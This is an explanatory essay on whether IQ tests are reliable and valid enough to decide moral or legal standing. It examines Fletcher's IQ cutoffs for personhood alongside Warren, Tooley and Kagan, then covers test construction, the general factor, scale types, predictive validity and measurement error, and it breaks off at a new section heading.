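# Can intelligence be measured reliably enough to decide moral or legal standing?

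## Proposals to make moral or legal standing depend on intelligence

Many philosophers have held that a being counts morally for its own sake only if it can reason, is aware of itself, or is intelligent enough. Some laws also make a right, duty or protection depend on a person's mental ability. Anyone who applies such a rule has to find out how much of the ability an individual has. Intelligence tests, which psychologists began to develop in the early twentieth century, are one way to do this, and in 1972 the American ethicist Joseph Fletcher proposed using them directly.

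Fletcher (1905–1991) was an Episcopal priest who later became an atheist, and an early and influential figure in bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology. In *Indicators of Humanhood* (1972), a four-page essay, he offered people who make medical decisions a profile of the human being in the moral sense. It consisted of fifteen positive and five negative propositions, and minimum intelligence headed the list. Macklin (1983), in *Personhood in the Bioethics Literature*, quotes the wording he published in 1979. A member of our species who scores below 40 on the Stanford-Binet, a long-established intelligence test, is "questionably a person; below the mark of 20, not a person". Both lines already stood in the 1972 essay, as the summary in Hauerwas (1973), in *The Retarded and the Criteria for the Human*, makes clear. ("Retarded" was then the usual word for people with an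 intellectual disability.)

The other positive indicators include self-awareness, self-control, a sense of past and future, concern for others, communication and curiosity. None has a numerical threshold. The last indicator is neocortical function, or activity in the outer layer of the brain that supports reasoning and language. Fletcher already called it the "cardinal indicator" in 1972 and held that the rest depend on it. He seems to have treated neocortical function and minimum intelligence as the same thing, but the two criteria would classify people differently. A patient in a persistent vegetative state meets neither, while a woman who scores 15 on an intelligence test fails the intelligence criterion but may be awake and attached to her family, with a working neocortex. Hauerwas, a theologian, added that the loss of neocortical function could mean anything from a brain recording that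 shows no activity to the beginnings of senility.

Fletcher cared about intelligence because he thought there was no person without a mind. In his view, biological life had no personal status before a minimum of intelligence developed or after it was permanently lost. In *Joseph Fletcher's Dark Dreams Becoming Our Reality*, published in First Things, Wesley J. Smith, a hostile critic, retells an exchange from a later Fletcher essay. A physician had described a patient, a boy with a very low IQ, who was plainly happy and human. Fletcher answered that happiness did not settle the question, because people with so little understanding could never be responsible for their actions. He wrote that they had no mind at all. That claim is hard to reconcile with an IQ scale, on which a person who scores 19 is only two points below a person who scores 21.

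An IQ is a test score that compares a person with others of the same age. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15, so about two in three people score between 85 and 115. A score of 40 is four standard deviations below the average. How much a decision can rely on a score depends partly on the score's reliability and validity. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error, and it runs from 0 to 1. When it is low, a person who retakes the test may well get a noticeably different result. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the intended property, for the intended use. Evidence that a test identifies children who will struggle at school supports using it for that purpose, but doesn't show whether the test can identify persons.

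Hauerwas questioned the validity of the intelligence test within a year of Fletcher's essay. He wrote that psychologists did not agree on what intelligence involves or on how the Stanford-Binet relates to it, so the one indicator that looked exact was in fact arbitrary. Farah and Heberlein (2007), in *Personhood and Neuroscience*, also found Fletcher's criterion arbitrary, but for a different reason. They praised him for being explicit and precise, but objected that there is no reason to prefer his numbers to nearby ones. A perfect test would resolve Hauerwas's doubt about what the score measures, but it would not justify drawing the line at 40.

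### Moral status, legal standing and single rights

Macklin observes that Fletcher never clearly said what follows when someone falls below the line. Much could follow, because "person" in this debate usually stands for the highest form of moral status. A being has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal whose suffering people have some reason to avoid for the animal's sake, whatever the consequences for anyone else. On some views, moral status comes in degrees, and the highest is full moral status. It brings a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or otherwise interfering with it, even when killing one such being would save several. Some philosophers add a strong reason to help it and to treat it fairly. Most people outside philosophy grant full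 moral status to all human infants and to conscious people with severe cognitive impairments.

Legal standing here means recognition in law as a holder of rights or protections, though lawyers also use the term for the narrower right to bring a particular lawsuit. Legal standing need not match moral status. Macklin's catalogue of positions includes King's 1979 argument that the law may have good reason to protect a fetus whether or not it is a person. Conversely, Farah and Heberlein mention Steven Wise, who held that the law wrongly treats certain animals as non-persons.

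Full standing also differs from any one right, duty or exemption. On the ordinary view, a seven-year-old has full moral status, yet adults may overrule many of her choices for her own good. A court may take away a man's power to sign contracts, or spare him a punishment it would impose on someone else, without implying that he matters less. Such rules can do great harm when officials apply them wrongly. But the person harmed keeps every other claim, including the claim to have the mistake corrected, while someone whom Fletcher's rule excludes loses the basis for making any claim.

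Intelligence can matter morally without affecting moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of death. The philosophers Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer both think that death is a smaller loss for most animals than for an ordinary adult human. If they are right, a rescuer has a stronger reason to save the human than to save a rabbit, even if the two have the same moral status. A rule that bases standing on intelligence also implies that the less intelligent being has a weaker claim even when the same thing is at stake for both.

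### Capacities in place of scores

Fletcher's number is unusual, because most philosophers who connect personhood with the mind have named a capacity without saying how much of it a person needs. Farah and Heberlein trace this approach to John Locke and Immanuel Kant. Locke defined a person as a thinking being with reason and reflection that can recognise itself as the same being at different times. Kant held that rational beings exist as ends in themselves and have a dignity that mere things lack. Farah and Heberlein also cite Daniel Dennett, who added language and the ability to see others as having minds, but conceded in 1978 that any "passing grade" for persons would be arbitrary.

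Two essays on abortion from the early 1970s gave this approach its best-known modern forms. Warren (1973), in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, distinguishes a genetic sense of "human", which covers every member of the species, from a moral sense, which covers the members of the moral community, who have full and equal rights. To work out who belongs to that community, Warren imagines a space traveller who meets unfamiliar beings and must decide whether they are people or a possible source of food. He would have to look for five traits: consciousness, especially the capacity to feel pain; reasoning, which Warren explains as a developed capacity to solve new and fairly complex problems; self-motivated activity; communication on indefinitely many topics; and self-awareness. Warren thinks consciousness and reasoning might be enough by themselves, and that a being with none of the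 five is certainly not a person. On this view, some humans are not people, including those who have permanently lost consciousness, and an advanced, self-aware computer could be a person.

Warren picks these traits because they belong to the concept of a person, which she takes to be nearly universal. She expects opponents of abortion to accept them on reflection, and admits that she has no further argument if they do not. Macklin thinks the case fails here, because Warren grants that "person" is partly a moral term, and people who disagree about whom to protect will therefore disagree about what the term covers. Macklin reads every definition in the debate as a proposal about how to treat some class of beings, and thinks writers draw the line according to values they already hold. She notes that high standards such as Warren's and Fletcher's exclude newborn babies, patients with dementia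 and many people with intellectual disabilities.

Warren's second criterion, the capacity to solve new problems, is close to what many intelligence tests aim to measure, but she does not propose scoring it. She says that the five traits would be hard to define precisely and that behavioural tests for them would be harder still to devise. She then assumes that her traveller can tell whether a being has them.

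Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*, holds that a being has a serious right to life only if it has the concept of a self that continues through time as a subject of experiences, and believes that it is such a self. He argues that someone has a right to something, roughly, if she can want it and others are obliged not to deprive her of it if she does. A being can want only what it has the concepts to represent. The right to life is essentially a right to continue existing as a subject of experiences, so only a being that can think of itself as such a subject can want what the right protects.

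Tooley accepts that a right to life cannot require an active desire to live, since killing people who are asleep, deeply depressed or indoctrinated violates their rights even if they have no present wish to live. He therefore requires only the capacity for that desire. A small child who inherits an estate is a harder case, because she cannot yet grasp what an estate is, but most people would say that she owns it. Tooley replies that she will gain the right to the estate when she is mature, and that nobody else has it until then. Readers who find that reply strained have a reason to doubt that rights depend on concepts, and therefore to doubt his whole requirement.

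A being can therefore have some rights but not others. According to Tooley, a newborn kitten cannot want its own future but can want a sensation to stop, so it may have a right not to be tortured but no right to life. Newborn babies are in the same position, a result that Tooley accepts and most people reject. His requirement also differs from Fletcher's in that it does not depend on how clever a being is compared with others of its age. A man with an IQ of 35 who looks forward to his sister's visit on Sunday, and remembers the last one, seems to meet Tooley's requirement, although Fletcher's rule puts his personhood in question.

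### Kagan's hierarchy

Fletcher and Tooley each draw a line that excludes some beings, whereas the Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan defends degrees of moral status. He does so in his book *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019) and summarises the argument in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*. He opposes those he calls "unitarians", who think that equal interests deserve equal weight whoever has them, so that a given pain matters as much in a mouse as in a person. Kagan argues that the features that give a being moral standing come in degrees and that, unless something special intervenes, we should expect beings with more of these features to count for more. He concludes that people count for more than animals, and some animals for more than others. He insists that animals still count for far more than current practice allows, and calls our treatment of them a moral horror.

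The features he means are psychological capacities in general, including emotional life and agency. Intelligence is only one of them, but when he sketches possible levels of animal status, he shifts to speaking of extremely, moderately and minimally intelligent animals.

Kagan lists three consequences that may trouble his readers. There could be beings with a higher status than ours. Humans with very severe cognitive impairments would have a lower status than other humans, although he thinks they would rank above animals with similar minds because they could have been persons. And since ordinary adults also differ in their capacities, some would have a slightly higher status than others, which Kagan calls the problem of normal variation. He is inclined to think these differences are too small to matter in practice, but he also offers a fuller answer for readers who are not satisfied with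 that.

Kagan recommends choosing moral rules that suit the real limits of the people who will follow them, including limits on what they can know. He calls this approach practical realism. A scale could give some creatures a status of 1, others 0.9, others 0.8 and so on, but the more levels it has, the harder it is to place anyone and the more mistakes people will make. He conjectures that the best rules would recognise about half a dozen levels at most. All ordinary adult humans would share one level, and people would normally place an animal by its species without examining it individually. There would still be exceptions for unmistakable cases, such as a dog that began to talk about its plans or a human with an extreme impairment. Kagan concedes that if people were bad enough at sorting, the best rules might recognise only one status for every being that counts morally. He thinks this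 is too pessimistic but accepts that the question is partly empirical.

### What each kind of rule asks of a measure

Fletcher and Tooley propose threshold criteria, which give a status to everyone above a line and no one below it. A graded criterion gives a being more status the more of the relevant property it has. Many views combine the two. Warren treats everyone above the line as equals, but says that below it a being's right to life grows stronger the more it resembles a person. Kagan's few levels of status have a threshold at each boundary.

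A test used to apply a threshold must be accurate for people near the cut-off, but errors elsewhere matter little. Suppose a test is often wrong by five points in either direction. Under Fletcher's rule, that error makes no difference to someone whose ability corresponds to a score of 100, but it could change the status of someone whose ability corresponds to 42. A test that is accurate on average across the population may still be inaccurate near the cut-off. The exact wording of the rule also matters. In Hauerwas's paraphrase, someone who scores exactly 20 is not a person, while the sentence Macklin quotes excludes only those below 20.

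Wrongly denying a being standing may be worse than wrongly granting it. Tooley thought it might take subtle experiments to find out when a child acquires the concept of a continuing self. In the meantime, he was content to pick a short period after birth, such as a week, during which he felt sure that no infant had the concept. He kept the period short so that any mistake would protect a being without the right to life rather than endanger one who had it. A rule-maker who applied the same caution to IQ would set the working cut-off well below the score at which moral standing supposedly begins.

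A better test could reduce ignorance of how much ability someone has, but it could not make a threshold less arbitrary or less vague, two problems that *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) helps to distinguish. A threshold is arbitrary if there is no sufficient reason to put it at one degree of ability rather than the next degree down. It is vague if there is no fact about whether some middling degrees suffice, so that even knowing everything about the individual would not settle the matter. Fletcher's band between 20 and 40, where a human being is "questionably" a person, seems meant to allow for a vague boundary, but it replaces one sharp edge with two. McMahan suggests recognising an intermediate status for the grey area, which changes the moral theory rather than the test.

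The 2025 paper's solution is to make the step at the threshold small, so that beings just above and just below it differ only moderately in status and large differences arise only between beings far apart. Measurement errors would also matter less, because putting someone on the wrong side of the threshold would change their status only moderately. At Fletcher's lower threshold, by contrast, one point separates someone whose personhood is doubtful from someone who is not a person.

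A ranking by intelligence requires a test that puts individuals in a reliable order. If each increase in capacity raised a person's status, as Kagan's two premises suggest before he brings in practical realism, a man who scored 106 would stand above a neighbour who scored 103. If the test had an error of five points either way, their order might reverse when they retook it the following week. Such errors affect a threshold mainly around one score, but they affect a ranking wherever two individuals score close together, as a great many ordinary adults do. A measure that put everyone in the right order would be good enough, even if it did not show how far apart they were.

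A rule that makes status proportional to capacity requires a measure of the ratios between capacities, not just a ranking. Suppose that a person's status is 1 and a dog's is 0.5, and that the moral weight of a pain is multiplied by status. Relieving the same pain in three dogs then takes priority over relieving it in one person. If the dog's status is 0.3, the person takes priority. Knowing only that people rank above dogs does not settle which comes first. IQ scores do not provide the ratio either, because test makers set the average at 100 by convention and no point on the scale represents an absence of intelligence. A score of 120 therefore does not represent twice as much of anything as a score of 60. A rule under which equal steps in capacity bring equal steps in status needs more than a ranking but does not need a true zero. It does need a guarantee that the step from 70 to 80 is as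 large as the step from 120 to 130.

Warren's own writing shows how uncertain a graded judgement can be without a measure. In 1973 she wrote that even a fully developed fetus is less like a person than the average fish. In a 1982 postscript, replying to the charge that her argument would permit infanticide, she described newborns as very close to being persons and compared killing them with killing dolphins or chimpanzees. Yet she also said that a newborn is not much more like a person than a fetus at nine months. Her criteria had not changed, but her estimate of how close a late fetus is to being a person had, and she had no measure to check it against.

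A rule that covers several groups or species needs one scale for all of them. A given score must represent the same amount of the ability in each group, or the rule will favour one group over another while appearing to treat them alike. The Stanford-Binet is a test for human beings, and an IQ compares a person with others of the same age, so Fletcher's IQ of 40 has no equivalent for a pig. Warren's five traits apply in principle to aliens and computers, but only because she leaves open how anyone would detect them. Kagan's scheme covers animals from flies to humans, but he offers his grouping only as an illustration because he says he knows too little about what different animals can do. It places squid in the top animal level with dolphins and great apes, one level above dogs, pigs and parrots.

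## How intelligence is turned into a test score

The Stanford-Binet, the test Fletcher used for his two cutoffs, descends from a scale that the French psychologist Alfred Binet and his student Théodore Simon published in 1905. French schools were already separating "normal" children from "defective" ones, whom they sent to special schools or institutions. Binet thought the methods for choosing these children were arbitrary and open to bias. *Intelligence Testing*, a textbook chapter by Crump (2021), notes that some ordinary children ended up in institutions by mistake.

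In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) wanted only to determine whether a child was behind on the day of the examination. He declined to say what had caused the delay or whether the child could catch up. He also warned against reading too much into comparisons with younger children. A fifteen-year-old who is just starting to speak resembles a three-year-old in that respect but may differ in many others.

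By 1909 Binet was complaining that some philosophers treated a person's intelligence as fixed, a view he called "brutal pessimism" (in the English translation printed in a Macmillan psychology textbook). His evidence came from special classes in Paris. Children who entered about three years behind in their studies were only two years behind after one year, so they had made two years' progress in one. He had no comparison group, and he admitted he could not separate gains in intelligence from gains in knowledge.

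Later research supports part of his warning. *Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit et al., 2024) combined 205 studies that had tested 87,408 people more than once. When people aged 20 retook a test five years later, their two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.76. (At 1, everyone would keep the same rank, and at 0, the first score wouldn't help predict the second.) If scores follow a bell curve, this means that in about 22 of every 100 randomly chosen pairs of people, the lower scorer would become the higher scorer over the five years, partly through random error. Preschool children's scores were much less stable. Even perfect stability would not show that ability is fixed, because a whole age group can improve without anyone changing rank.

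### From tasks to a single number

Binet and Simon chose their tasks by trial and error, discarding many after trying them on patients at the Salpêtrière hospital and pupils in Paris primary schools. They wanted to fit at least ten varied tasks into twenty minutes. None could require reading or writing, because they hoped to measure intelligence separately from schooling. In the easiest, the examiner moved a lighted match to see whether the child's eyes followed it. In another, the child had to tell a piece of chocolate from a block of wood by sight.

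The harder tasks mostly tested judgement, which Binet considered the core of intelligence, and he gave memory a much smaller role. At the time, he was observing a girl whose memory was far better than his own, yet he classed her as having a serious intellectual disability. Someone who thought memory was central would have built a different scale and might have ranked her near the top. The choice of tasks therefore reflects a view of what intelligence is.

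The examiner next has to turn a child's behaviour into points. Binet warned that beginners talk too much and give away answers, and he advised sending a silent child away until another day because the examination depends on the child's goodwill. Modern test manuals contain fixed instructions and scoring rules to limit the examiner's influence. The points add up to a raw total, which means little by itself because 31 correct answers out of 50 could be a good or poor result, depending on how hard the test is.

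Test makers interpret a person's total score by comparing it with norms, which are the results of a sample of people. Binet tested hundreds of children and found, on Crump's reading of the results, that a typical seven-year-old could repeat about three long sentences and a typical eleven-year-old about five. Binet then expressed a child's performance as a mental age. A child with a mental age of seven had done about as well as the seven-year-olds in his sample.

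Early IQs were literally quotients. The examiner divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old with a mental age of eight had an IQ of 80. The method breaks down for adults, because performance does not keep rising with age. A woman of 40 who did as well as the average 20-year-old would have an IQ of 50. Test makers now compare people directly with others of the same age:

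IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − average for that age) ÷ (standard deviation for that age)

Suppose ten-year-olds average 25 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 4. A ten-year-old who scores 31 is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which gives her an IQ of 122.5. If thirteen-year-olds average 31, a thirteen-year-old with the same answers has an IQ of 100. In practice, many test makers start from a person's rank within the age group and assign the IQ that belongs to that rank on a bell curve. Someone who ranks 84th from the bottom out of 100 gets an IQ of about 115, whatever the raw scores were.

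A full test repeats this process for several subtests and combines the results. IQ tests typically include 11 to 17 measures, according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, a study that applied a similar approach to birds. This table uses invented correlations between four measures, which are enough to show how the combination works.

| | Vocabulary | Patterns | Memory | Speed |
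|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Patterns | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Memory | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Speed | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

A man who scored two standard deviations below the average on each of four subtests would have an overall IQ of 60, even though each score alone corresponds to an IQ of 70. His four results add up to −8, and totals in this population have a standard deviation of about 3, so his total is roughly 2.7 standard deviations below the average. His overall IQ is lower than 70 because it reflects how unusual his whole performance is, and few people do so badly on all four subtests. A legal rule with a cutoff of 65 would place him above the line if officials averaged his subtest scores and below it if they used his overall IQ.

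Norms are also based on few people, if any, at the low scores that mattered to Fletcher. On a perfect bell curve, about one person in 32,000 scores below 40, so a norm sample of 2,000 people would probably include nobody that low. Genetic conditions and brain injuries make such scores more common than the curve implies, but they remain rare. A test maker can recruit extra people with severe disabilities, extend the scale by calculation, or set a minimum score, which in many current tests is about 40. Fletcher's lower line, at 20, is far below the scores found in an ordinary norm sample.

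### What the general factor is

All six correlations in the table are positive, so people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Real tests of mental ability show the same pattern, which psychologists call the positive manifold. The pattern does not depend on the exact tasks, and *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) notes that researchers have found it in many populations.

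In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman introduced factor analysis, a way to find a few dimensions that account for many correlations. A single dimension, called g or the general factor, is enough to account for the correlations in the table. Each test's correlation with g is called its loading, and the loadings here are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for patterns, 0.6 for memory and 0.5 for speed. Multiplying the loadings of any two tests gives the correlation between them, so the correlation between vocabulary and patterns is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in a test that g accounts for, which is 64 per cent for vocabulary but only 25 per cent for speed.

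The average share in the table is just under 44 per cent. In real intelligence tests it is usually between 40 and 60 per cent, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. Loadings vary considerably between tasks, from 0.28 to 0.73 in *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, a 2026 study of brain networks. Real correlations are also less tidy than invented ones. For instance, vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more closely with each other than with mental rotation. Researchers therefore usually add narrower factors, such as verbal ability, below g.

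Spearman believed that g was a real mental energy that every task draws on. Later researchers have proposed processing speed, brain size and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) as causes of g. Each seems to contribute to intelligence, but none is generally accepted as the single cause. Kovacs and Conway (2019) think that g only appears to explain anything. A general factor follows mathematically whenever all the correlations between tests are positive, so finding one largely restates the correlations it was supposed to explain.

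Another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed in 1916 that the same correlations could arise without any general ability. He supposed that each test draws on a sample from many small, unrelated abilities, and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. If there are 100 such abilities, and the vocabulary test uses 64 of them and the patterns test uses 49, chosen at random, the two tests will share about 31. Their correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of 64 × 49, or 0.56, as in the table. If memory uses 36 abilities and speed uses 25, the other correlations also match the table.

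Critics of this sampling theory, notably Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, even though the theory implies that such tests draw on few of the small abilities. They added that some seemingly unrelated tasks correlate strongly while some similar ones correlate only modestly, and that brain damage can impair one specific ability and spare the rest. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, doubt that the evidence for these objections is solid.

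The mutualism model, proposed by van der Maas and colleagues in 2006, attributes the correlations between mental abilities to the way those abilities develop in childhood. They compare the mind to a lake in which clear water, plants and fish support one another. Lakes that do well on one of these measures might do well on all of them, even though no single underlying factor causes this. Abilities could interact in a similar way. For example, a better memory could help a child learn better strategies, which then make her memory more efficient.

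In the model, each ability grows until it reaches a level that depends on its own limit, K, and on the help it gets from other abilities. With two abilities and a modest amount of help, the final levels are:

x₁ = K₁ + 0.2x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + 0.2x₁

Suppose K₁ and K₂ are unrelated and vary equally from person to person. A child with a high limit for memory is then no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for reasoning. But the final levels, x₁ and x₂, still have a correlation of about 0.38, because each limit affects both abilities.

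Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway proposed in 2016, develops Thomson's idea. It holds that most mental tests require executive processes, which keep attention on a goal and shut out distractions, so a weakness in these processes limits performance on many tests at once. A person with strong executive processes may still lack the particular verbal or spatial skills that a task requires. This would explain why test scores correlate more strongly among people with low ability than among people with high ability, and why people's worst performances on a task predict g better than their best ones.

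### Evidence about the rival explanations

A good statistical fit cannot show whether a single cause underlies test scores. Kovacs and Conway describe a simulation in which no ability was common to all the tests, yet a standard model with a strong g still fitted the data. Van der Maas and colleagues showed in 2017 that, in the simplest case, mutualism and a single common factor imply the same relations among test scores. Evidence about how abilities change, or about what causes them, is more useful. Those who believe in a single cause need to identify it. If mutualism is right, growth in one ability should lead to later growth in others. Process overlap theory implies that tests should correlate less among people with strong executive processes.

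Several studies have looked for the growth that mutualism predicts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Abilities Seem to Reinforce Each Other in Adolescence* describes how Rogier Kievit's team tested 785 people aged 14 to 24 on vocabulary and abstract puzzles, then again about eighteen months later. Mutualism explained the changes better than the alternatives, and researchers later found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight. *Longitudinal study links associative learning gains to later improvements in fluid intelligence* (Petrova, 2026) describes how Xuezhu Ren and colleagues followed 160 Chinese schoolchildren for three years. When children did better than their own usual level at learning associations, they tended to gain more in reasoning the following year, and the reverse was also true.

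These studies only observed children, so a third influence could still underlie both abilities. Researchers could instead train one ability and see whether the others improve, but such training usually helps only closely related skills. This is evidence against strong links between distant abilities, but the mutualism model requires only a few weak ones.

*How to compare psychometric factor and network models* (2020) reanalysed data from the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test, and found support for a network of connected abilities. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (2025) examined 12 tests and found an average genetic correlation of 0.45 between them, which fell to about zero once the researchers removed the part they attributed to a genetic g. This suggests that one dimension summarises the genetic overlap well,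 but it doesn't show that the dimension is a single biological cause, because removing a good summary of any set of correlations will make most of them disappear.

Some researchers defend a compromise. *Getting Spearman off the skyhook*, a reply to process overlap theory, suggests that g may be the sum of many separate influences in the brain and still be a real cause of performance at the psychological level. van der Maas and colleagues also accept that a common cause, overlapping samples and mutual support could all play a part. So far, the evidence for mutual support in development is fairly good, and nobody has identified a single cause.

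Whether the general factor, g, is a real property or only an index matters for a rule that bases standing on intelligence. If g is a real property, it causes test scores as temperature causes a thermometer reading. If it is only an index, it summarises abilities without causing them, as a cost-of-living figure summarises prices. A rule-maker who used such an index would have to defend the mixture of abilities in it, much as an official has to defend the choice of goods behind a cost-of-living figure. IQ would still not be an arbitrary ranking. Kovacs and Conway, who think g is an index, note that large and varied sets of tests yield practically the same general factor.

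### Order, distance and zero

Measurement scales differ in how much their numbers mean. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so four metres is twice two metres. Binet claimed only an order for his intelligence scale. He reasoned that two people's intelligence cannot be laid side by side like two pieces of string, so strictly speaking the scale gave "a classification, a hierarchy". He thought that was enough for practical purposes.

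IQ has no true zero, so "twice as intelligent" has no meaning on its scale. If test makers set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, scores of 120 and 60 would become 633 and 233, and the first would no longer be twice the second. The same happens when 20 and 10 degrees Celsius are converted to 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit.

Equal gaps in IQ don't necessarily represent equal gaps in ability, even though they stay equal when the scores are converted to other units. Suppose that Ana is exactly average for her age, Ben does better than 84 per cent of the age group and Carla does better than 98 per cent. On a test that converts ranks to a bell curve, their IQs will be about 100, 115 and 130, whether Carla got two more questions right than Ben or twenty more. Counting correct answers wouldn't show whether the gaps in ability are equal either, because a test maker could widen the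 gap between Ben and Carla by adding hard questions.

Item response theory, a family of statistical methods behind many modern tests, offers a more principled unit. In its simplest form, each equal step up the scale multiplies a person's odds of answering a given question correctly by the same amount. Some psychologists regard the result as an interval scale. But the data alone do not show which steps represent equal differences in ability, because a scale with the steps stretched at the top would fit the same answers equally well if the formula linking ability to success were changed to match.

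How an intelligence test ranks people depends partly on which tasks it includes. Binet found no task for which the children who passed it also passed all the easier ones and failed all the harder ones. One child may earn more points on memory tasks and another on reasoning tasks, so a different selection of tasks may reverse their order. IQ therefore supports at most a rough ranking of people, not a rule under which every additional ten points adds the same amount of moral status.

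### What scores predict

The best case for intelligence tests is that they predict things that matter, which a test that measured nothing important would be unlikely to do. Some earlier tests failed to predict such things. In the 1890s the American psychologist James McKeen Cattell measured the reaction times, grip strength and sensory abilities of students at Columbia University, but the results had no consistent relation to their grades, as Crump recounts. Modern tests do much better. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, general ability predicts academic achievement, job performance, income, health and length of life.

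Although test scores predict school achievement, good grades may also partly explain a high score. A review of school achievement and mental ability, whose abstract Psyciencia reproduces, found that reading and mathematics predict later reasoning, as well as the reverse, and that academic teaching improves reasoning. The link between test scores and education may also not run through general ability alone. *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors*, a 2025 study, compared 20 traits and health outcomes with a genetic factor for general ability (g) and found signs of more specific pathways for five of them, including how far people went in education.

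Psychologists agree that scores predict job performance but disagree about how strongly. An employer can compare scores with performance only among the people it hired. If it hired mostly high scorers, their scores vary little, and the correlation between score and performance is lower than it would be among all applicants. Random error in supervisors' ratings lowers the correlation further. Researchers therefore correct the observed correlation upwards, and much of the dispute is about how large the corrections should be.

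An invented example shows how much the corrected correlation depends on the analyst's assumptions. Suppose the observed correlation between test scores and job ratings is 0.25. One analyst assumes the ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and that scores vary 1.5 times as much among applicants as among employees. The standard formulas give a corrected correlation of 0.49. A second analyst assumes a reliability of 0.8 and a ratio of 1.1, and gets 0.30 from the same data. The higher scorer in a random pair of applicants would be the better worker about two times in three if the first analyst is right, and about three times in five if the second is. Either correlation could help a firm that hires hundreds of people, but both leave much room for error about any one person.

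### Why predicting grades does not validate a test of standing

A school that wants to know which six-year-olds will need extra help can test them, wait three years and see how they did. If the predictions were poor, it can drop the test. Nobody can check a test of moral standing this way, because no later event reveals which children counted morally for their own sake. Using a score to decide moral standing first requires a moral argument for which property matters, and then evidence that the score measures that property.

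If reasoning is the property that matters, a test's ability to predict school grades is some evidence in its favor, because school work requires reasoning. But family income also predicts grades, and it doesn't measure a child's ability to reason. Most of the pupils studied also score far above 40, so we can learn little from their grades about what a score of 25 means.

Test makers also have a reason to leave out the capacities that many philosophers consider most important, because a question that almost everyone answers correctly does not help to rank people. Tooley's criterion requires awareness of oneself as continuing through time, which most people past infancy have. Binet's scale did include tasks simple enough for a baby, such as following a lighted match, but those tested perception and attention. A child could fail nearly every question on a modern IQ test and still know that she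 is the person who went to the beach last summer and wants to go again.

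## How far one person's score can be wrong

Even if lawmakers agreed on the ability that matters and had a test that measured it, they would have to judge each person from one or two sittings, and few people get exactly the same score every time. A woman who scores 72 might have scored 69 after a bad night, or 75 if the test had included more words she knew. Psychologists can estimate the size of such errors, but the figures in test manuals usually leave some of them out.

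### Random error around the true score

Classical test theory, the oldest mathematical account of test scores, starts from one equation:

observed score = true score + error

A person's true score is the average they would get if they could take the same test many times, with no sitting affecting another. Nobody can observe it directly, because people get tired and remember the questions. It is also not the same as intelligence. If the questions require good eyesight, a man who always takes the test without his glasses will have a low true score, and this is not counted as error in classical test theory.

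The theory assumes that errors average out to zero and have no relation to true scores. The variance of the observed scores (the square of their standard deviation) is then the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Since reliability is the share that comes from true scores, the share that comes from errors is 1 minus the reliability. The square root of the error variance is the standard error of measurement (SEM), the typical distance between an observed score and the true score:

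SEM = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

If an IQ test has a reliability of 0.96, its standard error of measurement (SEM) is 15 × √0.04, or 3 points. A person's observed score will be within 3 points of the true score about two times in three, and within 6 points about 95 times in 100.

Suppose a rule draws a line at 70 and a woman scores 72. The simplest calculation centres a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 on her score. About 25 per cent of that curve lies at or below 70, so there seems to be a one in four chance that her true score is 70 or below.

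This calculation ignores how common different true scores are. The general population contains about twice as many people with a true score of 75 as with a true score of 69. Both are 3 points from 72, so someone who scores 72 is more likely to be a 75 on a bad day than a 69 on a good one. The best estimate of her true score is therefore closer to the average than the score she got, an adjustment that allows for what statisticians call regression to the mean:

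estimated true score = 100 + 0.96 × (72 − 100) = 73.1

The standard error of this estimate is the SEM multiplied by the square root of the reliability, or 2.9 points. The chance that her true score is 70 or below falls from 25 to about 14 per cent.

That answer depends on comparing her with the general population. Suppose a psychologist compares her instead with the clients of the clinic that tested her, who have an average IQ of 65 and a standard deviation of 10. The SEM is still 3, but the reliability within the clinic is only 0.91 because the clients differ less from one another. Her estimated true score is now 71.4, and the chance that it is 70 or below rises to about 32 per cent.

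The psychologist cannot choose the right population using statistics alone. The woman is an adult, a client of the clinic and perhaps someone with a particular genetic condition, and each of those groups has its own average. To predict how she would do in a training course, the psychologist could use whichever group gave the best predictions. But if a rule about standing worked this way, two people who gave identical answers could receive different statuses because they belonged to different groups. Officials could avoid this by using unadjusted scores, but their estimates would be less accurate.

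With the same reliability of 0.96 and scores that follow a bell curve, a cutoff of 70 would put fewer than one person in a hundred on the wrong side, because nearly everyone is too far from it for a few points to matter. Lawmakers could truthfully call the test more than 99 per cent accurate. But only about 2.3 per cent of people score below 70, and about 23 per cent of them would be excluded by mistake, because their true scores are above it.

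### What a second test adds

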